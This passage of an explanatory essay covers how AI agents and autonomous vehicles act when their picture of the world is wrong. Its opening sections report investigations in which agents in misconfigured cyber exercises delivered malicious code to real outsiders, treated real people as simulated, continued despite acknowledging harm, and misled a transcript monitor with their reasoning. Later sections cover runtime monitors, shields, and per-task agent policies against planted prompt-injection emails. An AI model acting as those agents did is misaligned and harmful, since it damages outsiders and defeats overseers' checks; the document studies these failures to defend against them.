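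Here the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. The system prompt describes a capture-the-flag competition and doesn't mention the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI never told the models to avoid it. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the exercises with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI added that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed instructions not to deceive people.

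Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

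*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's investigation and lists similar cases at other companies. Meta published a statement in August about a misconfigured outside test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September, NBC News reported that Google had acknowledged that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

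### Replaying the attack with a corrected map

The AISI researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. When the record of a model's work grows too long, the model can summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. The summary described the maintainers as "personas" and used the word "sim", so the researchers first replaced such terms with neutral ones.

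They then added clarifications, in nine versions with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16. One clarification was that the maintainers were not among the exercise's authorised targets, and another was that the attack would affect real people. They let each model continue 25 times from each version, for a total of 225 runs per model. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they stopped and asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

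With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. The edited summaries still listed steps of the old attack among the things to do next, so the model's notes were contradictory. That may explain some hesitation about which line to follow, but it hardly explains why the model continued the attack in all 25 runs with the 16 clarifications.

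Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Across ten models, agents continued the attack or prepared for it in 42% of runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

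Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most. In 90% of its answers it cited a file in the project containing instructions for Claude, though any developer who codes with Claude might have one. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of simulation. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured simulation, whereas ordinary confusion should also have produced some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

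A replay starts in the middle of an attack, so it doesn't show how often a model would begin one. To measure this, the researchers built 100 new simulated scenarios in which the models started from a summary of failed attempts at an exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
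| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops when an attack looks too difficult might go ahead when one looks easy. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

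### Do models know when they are in a test?

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake seems to change its behaviour in the opposite direction from one that suspects someone is testing its conduct.

Models did more harm when they believed their surroundings were fake. Anthropic built its own simulated version of the misconfigured exercises, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated something as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. The newer models reached such conclusions less often and were less likely to do severe harm when they did. But because the environment really was simulated, some of these conclusions may have been justified.

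Models that suspected their conduct was being tested tended to do less harm. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the scenario's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is even harder to interpret. It correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of runs, which broke the rules of the exercise even in a simulation.

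Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real use as a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Most of that work is presumably harmless, but the rate is high enough that developers can't treat "this is only a simulation" in a model's reasoning as reliable.

### Three explanations

The false description may have caused the harm, the models may have failed to revise a false belief, or they may have known the systems were real and acted anyway. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to have a belief. But if a belief controls an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from the edited point.

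| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real network, such as genuine certificate details | Acted outside its sandbox about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Internal research model | An opening to its own reasoning that stated the target was real | Backed off in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
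| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a years-old business | Engaged with the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Never engaged |

The internal research model fits the second explanation best, because its behaviour followed a mistaken belief. Still, the 5.5% figure suggests that the model was lucky to stop in the original run. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left those targets alone but always looked for others that might be simulated.

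Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further evidence of this did not change its behaviour. It was mistaken about its permission, and evidence about that did change what it did. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that nobody had. This resembles the third explanation, except that the model seems to have acted on an unchecked assumption rather than knowingly broken a rule.

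Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. Just before it committed to its plan, signs of a real network raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. So the attack can't have depended on sincere certainty that everything was fake. But Mythos 5 abandoned the upload because of one definite line, so it wasn't indifferent to whether the target was real. Most likely, it treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

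There is weaker evidence that the model had information it left out of its writing. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and these detected a signal that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the written reasoning called it simulated. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

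AISI's replay does not prove the third explanation. Mythos 5 called the attack harmful and also attacked, but the answers and the attacks come from separate runs, and a model that answers a question correctly may never reason about it while working on a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

The false description can't be the whole cause, because Mythos 5 decided that a real developer was simulated even though AISI's system prompt contained no claim that the internet was fake. In Anthropic's cases the description clearly contributed, since the models began with a wrong account of where they were. How much is unknown, because Anthropic reran the incidents from partway through, not from the start with an accurate prompt. Anthropic is probably right that isolating the test environments would have prevented all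 four incidents, whatever the models believed.

### How this differs from a road map

A driverless car can't reinterpret its map, and canPass gives it the same answer about a lane whether it is late or early. An agent, however, receives its map as text and can infer permissions that nobody wrote. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but they gave no reason to think that an internet connection, if there was one, would lead only to simulated companies. Mythos 5 assumed this itself, and that assumption made the attack look acceptable.

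The agent can also reinterpret contrary evidence to fit the map. When a car's camera detects a crossing that the map lacks, software can flag the difference. Mythos 5, however, called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" after it found a number of real internet domains. Compaction makes such guesses last longer. In AISI's incident, the model described real people as personas in its own summary, then kept working from that summary as if it were a record.

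Written instructions also become less effective as the model takes more turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A network limit enforced outside the model doesn't become less effective in this way.

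An agent's claim that a system is simulated can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

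## What should a system do when it finds its map wrong?

Detecting a mismatch helps only if the system can still respond safely. That is hard to guarantee, because much of the evidence that a system is safe, including any formal proof, depends on the map or model that has just turned out to be wrong.

A safety proof about a model shows that the system stays safe if the world fits the model. If the world doesn't fit, the proof doesn't show whether the system is safe or in danger. As Mitsch and Platzer (2016) put it in *ModelPlex*, "all bets are off". They accept that no model of a physical system is perfect, so their method checks during operation whether the proof still applies.

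### Checking a proof's assumptions

The running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds m litres and now contains x, and the controller chooses a new flow f at least every ε seconds. The controller may drain the tank at up to 1 litre a second or fill it at up to (m − x)/ε, which cannot overfill it before the next decision. If m is 50, x is 45 and ε is 10, the controller may add up to 0.5 litres a second. Any controller that obeys this limit is safe, provided the water level changes as the chosen flow implies.

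A simple alarm that goes off above 50 litres would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex instead derives a formula from the model and uses it to compare each reading with the one before. For the tank, the main conditions are

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where the plus signs mark the later values and t⁺ is the time between the readings. If the controller adds 0.3 litres a second for 10 seconds, the level should rise from 45 to 48. If it rises to 49, nothing in the model can explain the reading, and the system switches to a fallback. The tank is still a litre short of overflowing.

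The method produces three kinds of runtime monitor:

- A model monitor checks whether the model allows the change that the sensors have just measured.
- A controller monitor checks a chosen action before it takes effect and replaces it if the model forbids it.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the action would stay safe until the next reading even if the world deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

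Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is safe at every reading if the model has been proved safe, the system starts in a state that the proof covers, and every pair of successive readings passes the model monitor. Anything that affects safety but that the model treats as constant, such as the size of the tank, must also stay constant.

This theorem doesn't cover the time between readings. Another theorem uses the prediction monitor to cover that time, but it holds only if the real deviation stays within the stated amount. If the world could differ from the model without limit, no method could guarantee safety, and the fallback would only be the best available attempt to limit harm.

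Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor for the ideal tank would constantly raise false alarms. Designers can build the expected errors into the model, but this requires a larger safety margin. If the level sensor may be wrong by 1 litre, the highest safe flow at a reading of 45 falls from 0.5 to 0.4 litres a second. Mitsch and Platzer also derived monitors for models of cruise control, a ground robot and the European train control system.

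This kind of monitor checks only what the model contains. It could detect a leaking valve because the model predicts the water level, but it would miss a police officer closing a lane if the road model didn't include officers.

### Shields and simpler controllers

A shield is software that blocks unsafe actions by another controller, often one that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance by treating control as a game against the environment. The shield permits an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

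Their example is also a tank, which holds 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds at a time. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. If the pipe actually delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow.

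The shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues could stop blocking actions altogether once the environment departs from its model. They count any such departure as a win for the system, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Under the rules of the game, every later action also counts as winning. This is mathematically sound, but a designer would want the shield to become stricter, so a shield of this kind needs a separate fallback for when its model fails.

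One option is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. A dissertation by Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module hands control to a simple, verified controller when the complex one can no longer be trusted. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't need to do the same job. In a robotaxi, it might only be able to stop the car.

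The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore treats the set of recoverable states as the main limit on any switching rule. There is no general formula for the rule, so engineers have to design it for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

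The two controllers can also fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a safety case has to examine the sensors, power and processors they share. The safety case should also examine any map they share. The Waymo car that hit a utility pole in Phoenix was pulling over at the time, and a fallback that pulls over using the same map could hit the same pole.

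### Braking on a wet road

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a barrier, and its software assumes that it can brake at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

v²/2a = 400/12 = 33 m

The software waits until the barrier is 35 m away and then brakes fully. But the road is wet, so the car slows at only 3 m/s² and needs 67 m to stop.

A runtime monitor could detect this after 0.2 seconds, when the speed should have dropped to 18.8 m/s but is still 19.4 m/s. By then the barrier is 31 m away and the car needs another 63 m to stop. The brakes are fully on, so the monitor has no better action to switch to, and the car hits the barrier at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

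To stop within 35 m on this road, the car would have had to slow to 14.5 m/s before it reached that point. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal has happened.

A prediction monitor would help if its designers had allowed for a wet road. If they had assumed braking of 3 to 6 m/s², the monitor would make the car brake 67 m from the barrier. If they had assumed 5 to 6 m/s², the car would not brake until 40 m and would still crash. The monitor's guarantee would not apply on this road, because it holds only when the car's braking is within the assumed range.

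The car could also learn about the road before it needs the brakes, from a rain sensor, a weather report or a car ahead. After one of its cars drove into flood water, Waymo used advance weather information to close roads to its fleet.

### Models that start out cautious

If the system always assumed a wet road, the car would be slow on dry days. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that start with a pessimistic assumption and relax it as measurements come in. In one example, a train has to stop before the point where its authority to move ends, but its braking rate is unknown. The shield first assumes the lowest rate the train might have, then lets it brake later as measurements of its response to commands tighten the estimate.

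Each estimate has a small chance of being wrong. The designers therefore set a total risk, ε, and each new estimate uses up part of it. Once the estimates have used up the total, they stop changing. If the assumptions hold, the train stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. In four case studies, agents with these shields never crashed, while agents without them reached unsafe states during training and, in all but one environment, afterwards too. Turning off the learning made the shielded agents perform worse in every case.

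The starting assumption still has to be true. The train example also assumes that the actual acceleration is a fixed linear function of the command, so the system can predict the effect of hard braking from gentle braking. But tyres on a wet road grip normally up to a limit and then slide, so a few gentle stops could make the estimate more optimistic without revealing that limit.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle uncertainty with a range of possible models. For each action, the shield uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. If a robot has crossed a slippery square 50 times without falling, a simple estimate puts its risk of falling at zero, but a 95% interval of the kind used in the paper runs up to 7%. After 1,000 safe crossings, the upper end drops to 0.4%. With an allowed risk of 5%, a shield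 based on the simple estimate would permit the crossing in both cases, while a robust one would permit it only after the 1,000 safe crossings.

In tests on simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when they had little data. The robust shields met that level, but agents using them earned less reward at first, and with very little data the researchers could not construct them. Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three runs, which was enough to detect large failures but not rare ones.

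These intervals describe the environment that produced the data. A thousand crossings of a dry floor provide little evidence about the same floor after a leak, so a robust shield still needs a monitor to detect when the environment has changed.

A system may also be able to replace its model while moving. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), a robot that meets an unknown obstacle keeps its old shield until it finds a new one that covers its current position, which prevents a gap in which neither shield applies. The obstacles in that problem don't move, which makes it easier to keep relying on the old shield.

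### When stopping is worth the cost

A car usually has only a probability that its map is wrong. Let p be that probability, H the harm of continuing when the map is wrong, and C the cost of stopping. Continuing has an expected cost of pH. If stopping prevents the harm, it costs C whether or not the map was wrong. The car should therefore stop when

p > C/H

Suppose, using invented values, that H is 1,000. On a quiet street, where the penalty for stopping is 5, the threshold is 0.5%. On a freeway, where a stationary car may be hit from behind, the penalty might be 100, and the threshold is then 10%. A change flag that is right 3.5% of the time, like a single flag from the imaginary detector discussed earlier, would justify stopping on the street but not on the freeway.

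The car would stop at every flag on the street, and 965 of every 1,000 stops would be unnecessary. Those 1,000 stops would cost 5,000 in total but avoid 35 harmful events that would have cost 35,000. Passengers would probably complain about the needless stops, and an operator that judged the system by complaints alone would set the threshold too high.

The rule also assumes that stopping prevents all of the expected harm. If stopping prevents only half of it, both thresholds double, to 1% and 20%. On the wet road, once the car is 35 m from the barrier, full braking reduces the force of the crash but no longer prevents it.

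The harms often fall on different people, too. A needless stop on a freeway endangers passengers and other drivers, while driving into a closed lane endangers road workers. An operator could estimate both risks correctly and still give too little weight to the workers' safety.

### Slowing down, narrowing the map and asking

Stopping and carrying on are rarely the only choices. Suppose that slowing down on the freeway costs 5 and prevents 60% of the harm. The expected costs are then as follows:

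| Chance that the map is wrong | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7 | 100 |
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| 30% | 300 | 125 | 100 |

Slowing down is the best choice between about 0.8% and 24%. Without that option, the car should stop at anything above 10%. Slowing also gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance, so the car can still stop if the evidence gets stronger. However, slowing down doesn't keep the car out of a closed lane.

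Narrowing the permitted set means withdrawing the permissions that depend on the doubtful part of the map and keeping the rest. If the map of one lane is in doubt, a car can remove that lane from its route and take another. This restricts the system only slightly if it can identify which part of the map is wrong. But if a junction has been rebuilt, there may be no good reason to trust the map of the next junction either.

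A person can bring in information that the machine doesn't have, but the machine still needs a safe way to wait for an answer.

| Fallback | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system can reach a safe resting state in time | Stopping may cause harm of its own |
| Slow down | The evidence is weak and more will arrive soon | The system may keep doing the wrong thing |
| Narrow the permitted set | The error affects a known part of the map | The alternatives may rely on the same error |
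| Ask a person | Requests are rare and the system can wait safely | Many requests may arrive at once |

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power outage that began at a substation knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that the cars stalled in intersections and blocked main roads. At least one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles.

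The cars' maps were presumably right about where the traffic lights stood, but the lights were temporarily out. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but that the cars sometimes ask for a "confirmation check" first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

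Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That may be right, but the company didn't say how many requests its cars made, how long the cars waited or how many of them blocked traffic. The 7,000 crossings aren't enough to work out how often the fallback failed.

A small increase in requests can cause a very large delay. Suppose that 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. (These figures are also invented, and real cars might move on or stop asking.)

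Human help is easiest to provide when cars need it at unrelated times. During an outage, every car in the area has the same reason to ask for help at once. Each stop also does more harm, because the streets are already crowded and emergency vehicles need to get through. If that harm rises from 5 to 100, the threshold for stopping rises from 0.5% to 10%. A car that decides as if it were the only one stopping will stop too readily.

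Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This seems sensible, because one dark signal might mean that a camera has failed, but a car needs less confirmation when it also has a report that the district has no power. The report works as a temporary correction to the map.

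Crossing more decisively is also risky. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where the four-way-stop rule does not apply. One of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned problems with following an officer's directions.

As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. A parked car gets in other people's way much less than one stopped in an intersection, so the fleet might have caused less disruption if Waymo had done this sooner.

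Autonomous-vehicle safety researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings argued that operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said. The proposal fits what happened during the outage, since testing one car would not reveal that an operator has too few people to respond to a thousand cars.

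### Pausing, undoing and refusing

A software agent can usually stop at once, because it has no momentum and won't block a street by stopping. But stopping doesn't undo what it has already done. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded during a misconfigured exercise stayed available until PyPI removed it.

Suppose the shop's refund agent finds that its tool has paid a customer $4,500 instead of $45. It can refuse any more refunds, which prevents further losses but leaves other customers waiting. It can pause and keep a record of the remaining requests until someone repairs the tool. Or it can try to undo the refund by asking for $4,455 back, which may not work if the customer has spent the money. An email or a leaked password is even harder to take back, because the recipient has already read it.

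Some software can undo changes reliably. A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. If an agent stops halfway through moving money between two accounts in the same database, the database undoes the first change. It normally can't undo anything outside the database, such as an email the agent sent along the way.

A pause can itself create a mismatch. Kim and Kang found that a tool's default recipient can change while a call waits for permission. An agent that resumes after a pause should therefore check the tool again before continuing with the plan it had approved.

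Stopping halfway can also do more harm than finishing or never starting. Suppose five programs share one database password and an agent has to replace it. If the agent cancels the old password first, then updates the programs one by one and pauses after the second, the other three are locked out. If it instead adds the new password first, updates all five programs, and then cancels the old password, it can pause at any point without locking any out.

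The safer order also helps if the map is incomplete, for example if a sixth program uses the password but isn't on the agent's list. If the agent checks whether anything still uses the old password before cancelling it, the agent can find that program while it still works. With the other order, the agent would find out when the program failed.

The threshold for stopping changes during the task. Suppose a wrong map would cause harm of 1,000, while stopping would cause harm of 5 before the agent cancels the old password and 300 while three programs are locked out. The threshold then rises from 0.5% to 30%, so a 5% chance that the list is wrong is enough reason not to start but not enough to stop midway. Like the car on the wet road, the agent needs to check before it reaches the point where stopping no longer helps.

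Refusing one action may not be enough when the agent's whole account of its surroundings is in doubt. Anthropic's internal research model, for instance, left alone the targets it recognised as real but kept looking for simulated ones. A better fallback would withdraw every permission that depended on the claim that the environment was simulated, including network access, until a person had checked that claim. Software outside the model would have to enforce this.

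## Can permissions be worked out on the spot instead?

A system needs a fallback for a wrong map only because it relies on a map made in advance. It could instead work out its permissions from the road in front of it or the task it has just received. Those permissions would always be up to date, but they would only be as good as the system's view of the road or its interpretation of the task.

### Drawing the road while driving

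In online mapping, a neural network draws lanes, road edges and crossings from the car's sensors as it drives. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Mercedes-Benz that uses six cameras. One part of the network combines their images into a grid of the road from above. Another part starts with random lines and corrects them over a few steps until they fit the grid. The system can produce about eight maps a second.

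Researchers score these maps out of 100 by comparing their lines with the lines on a correct map. In the main test of *NavMapFusion*, a line could count as correct if it was within 1 to 2 m of the true one. This is a loose standard for a car that has to stay in its lane, and far looser than the standard for an HD map.

The scores also drop quickly with distance. Monninger and colleagues compared cameras alone with cameras plus an ordinary navigation map, which shows roads as single lines without lanes.

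| Area around the car | Cameras only | Cameras and navigation map |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m × 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 80 m × 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| 100 m × 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| 120 m × 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| 150 m × 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 |

The first two rows use a stricter standard than the others. The car is in the middle of each area, so even the largest area extends only 75 m ahead. The navigation map makes no difference close to the car, where the cameras work best, but it helps a lot at longer distances.

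Networks also do much worse in places unlike those they were trained on. Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, tested one on a golf cart at a university campus in San Diego. It scored 48.8 on the public dataset it was trained on, but only 14.8 on a second public dataset and 13.0 on the campus. Training on campus data raised the campus score to 56.9, but the researchers first had to make an HD map of 3.3 km of campus road to get that data. The test scenes came from the same roads as the training scenes, so the score on a new campus would probably be lower.

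At one construction site, the network correctly drew the road as narrowed by temporary barriers, although an older satellite image showed it at full width. Nearby, where orange traffic posts hid part of the road, the network drew its shape poorly.

Even a perfectly drawn lane may lack the rule about who can use it. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) note in *ArgoTweak* that no current map-drawing network distinguishes bus lanes or bike lanes from other lanes. A car relying only on such a network could treat an empty bus lane as open.

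### Developers with and without HD maps

Tesla is the best-known developer that drives without HD maps, and the British company Wayve takes a similar approach. They mainly argue that detailed maps are expensive to make and maintain, and that a car that can interpret any road could in principle drive anywhere.

Waymo keeps its detailed maps. Nuro researchers Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue for a compromise in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*. They say that drawing accurate maps from sensors at a useful range is still hard except on highways and simple roads. But old maps are often available and roads change slowly, so a network that starts from an old map would mostly have to correct small differences. Monninger and colleagues want to replace the HD map with a navigation map, which is cheaper and covers far more roads. Wild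 and colleagues, some of whom work for the truck maker TRATON, would keep HD maps but have fleets continually check and update them.

A service without HD maps can still have a geofence, as Tesla's robotaxi service did when it opened within a fixed part of Austin in June 2025. The boundary needs only a few coordinates, and an operator may want one because it has tested its cars only in that area or has permission to operate only there. The boundary is still a prior map, so it can permit a flooded street inside it or exclude a safe one outside.

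### An old map as a hint

Giving the network an old map raises its score, but the network may just be copying that map. Bateman and colleagues tested this with Nuro's 2020 map and recordings from late 2023, choosing 1,240 scenes in which the road had really changed. A model trained on correct maps learned to copy whatever map it received, but it still scored 82 out of 100 because most features in each scene had not changed.

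Other models were trained on maps with artificial errors, such as missing or shifted lines. A model trained on maps with small errors of every kind scored 99 on artificial changes and 86 on real ones. The best version beat plain copying by only about four points on real changes.

*ArgoTweak* suggests that training on more realistic map errors helps. Wild and colleagues edited maps by hand to imitate plausible changes, such as a widened road or a new merge, and tested models on real changes from the Argo dataset. A model trained on scripted edits was 36.0 points less accurate at detecting real changes than artificial ones. The gap was 3.5 points for the model trained on the hand-made edits.

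The usual score did not reflect most of this improvement. The network scored 39.4 without an old map and between 71.5 and 77.7 with one, regardless of how the researchers had made the training errors. But only the model trained on hand-made edits reproduced complex changes. Wild and colleagues tested a version of that model separately on unchanged parts of the map, where it scored 78.5, and on changed parts, where it scored 14.0. The second score is low partly because the model also had to name the type of change. Still, a good average score is weak evidence that a car will get its permissions right on a street that has just changed.

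Monninger and colleagues deleted random lines from the navigation map during testing and found that once more than 70% were missing, the network did worse than with no map. Training with some lines missing made the decline more gradual. Leaving out 10% in training worked best overall, while leaving out 30% gave more stable results when most of the map was missing during testing.

A map of the wrong place lowered the score even more. When the researchers always gave the network a map from another recorded location, its score fell from 26.6 to 17.8, below the 22.4 for cameras alone. Training with the wrong map 10% of the time largely solved this. The network then scored 24.0 with a wrong map, but only 24.7 with the right one, so it had learned to rely less on good maps too.

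In one night scene, the network left out a side road that was missing from the navigation map. Monninger and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network relied too much on the map. But the version without a map missed the same road, so poor light may have been the main cause.

### A policy for each task

The user's request is a software agent's closest equivalent to the road ahead. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request and information the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and folder names, but not the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy.

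In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy bars the agent from deleting anything and lets it send mail only from Alice's account, to addresses at her workplace, with "urgent" in the subject line.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems to another employee.

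| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to do what the urgent emails requested. Every task required a change, so the strict policy was bound to score zero, which makes the comparison with it less impressive than it looks. The security test was also very small, with only one planted email.

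The policy writer's limited view protects it but also causes wrong refusals. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the writer can't predict which actions the email will require. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections. Conseca assumes the model writing the policy is safe, and it judges actions one at a time, so a hijacked agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

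Checks on single actions can also miss a step that the agent skips, such as confirming a customer's identity. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned company policies into flow charts beforehand and had a second model track the agent's place in them during each conversation. The share of customer-service tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to do what Alice's to-do email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This would widen the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent knows the name of the Slack account, the model limits posts to that account, and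 this narrower policy takes effect automatically.

One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the model, permission to send email would require approval because it would widen the policy again. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether each change widens or narrows the policy, so the planted text can't influence the result.

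Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo with human-written policies. No attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks while under attack.

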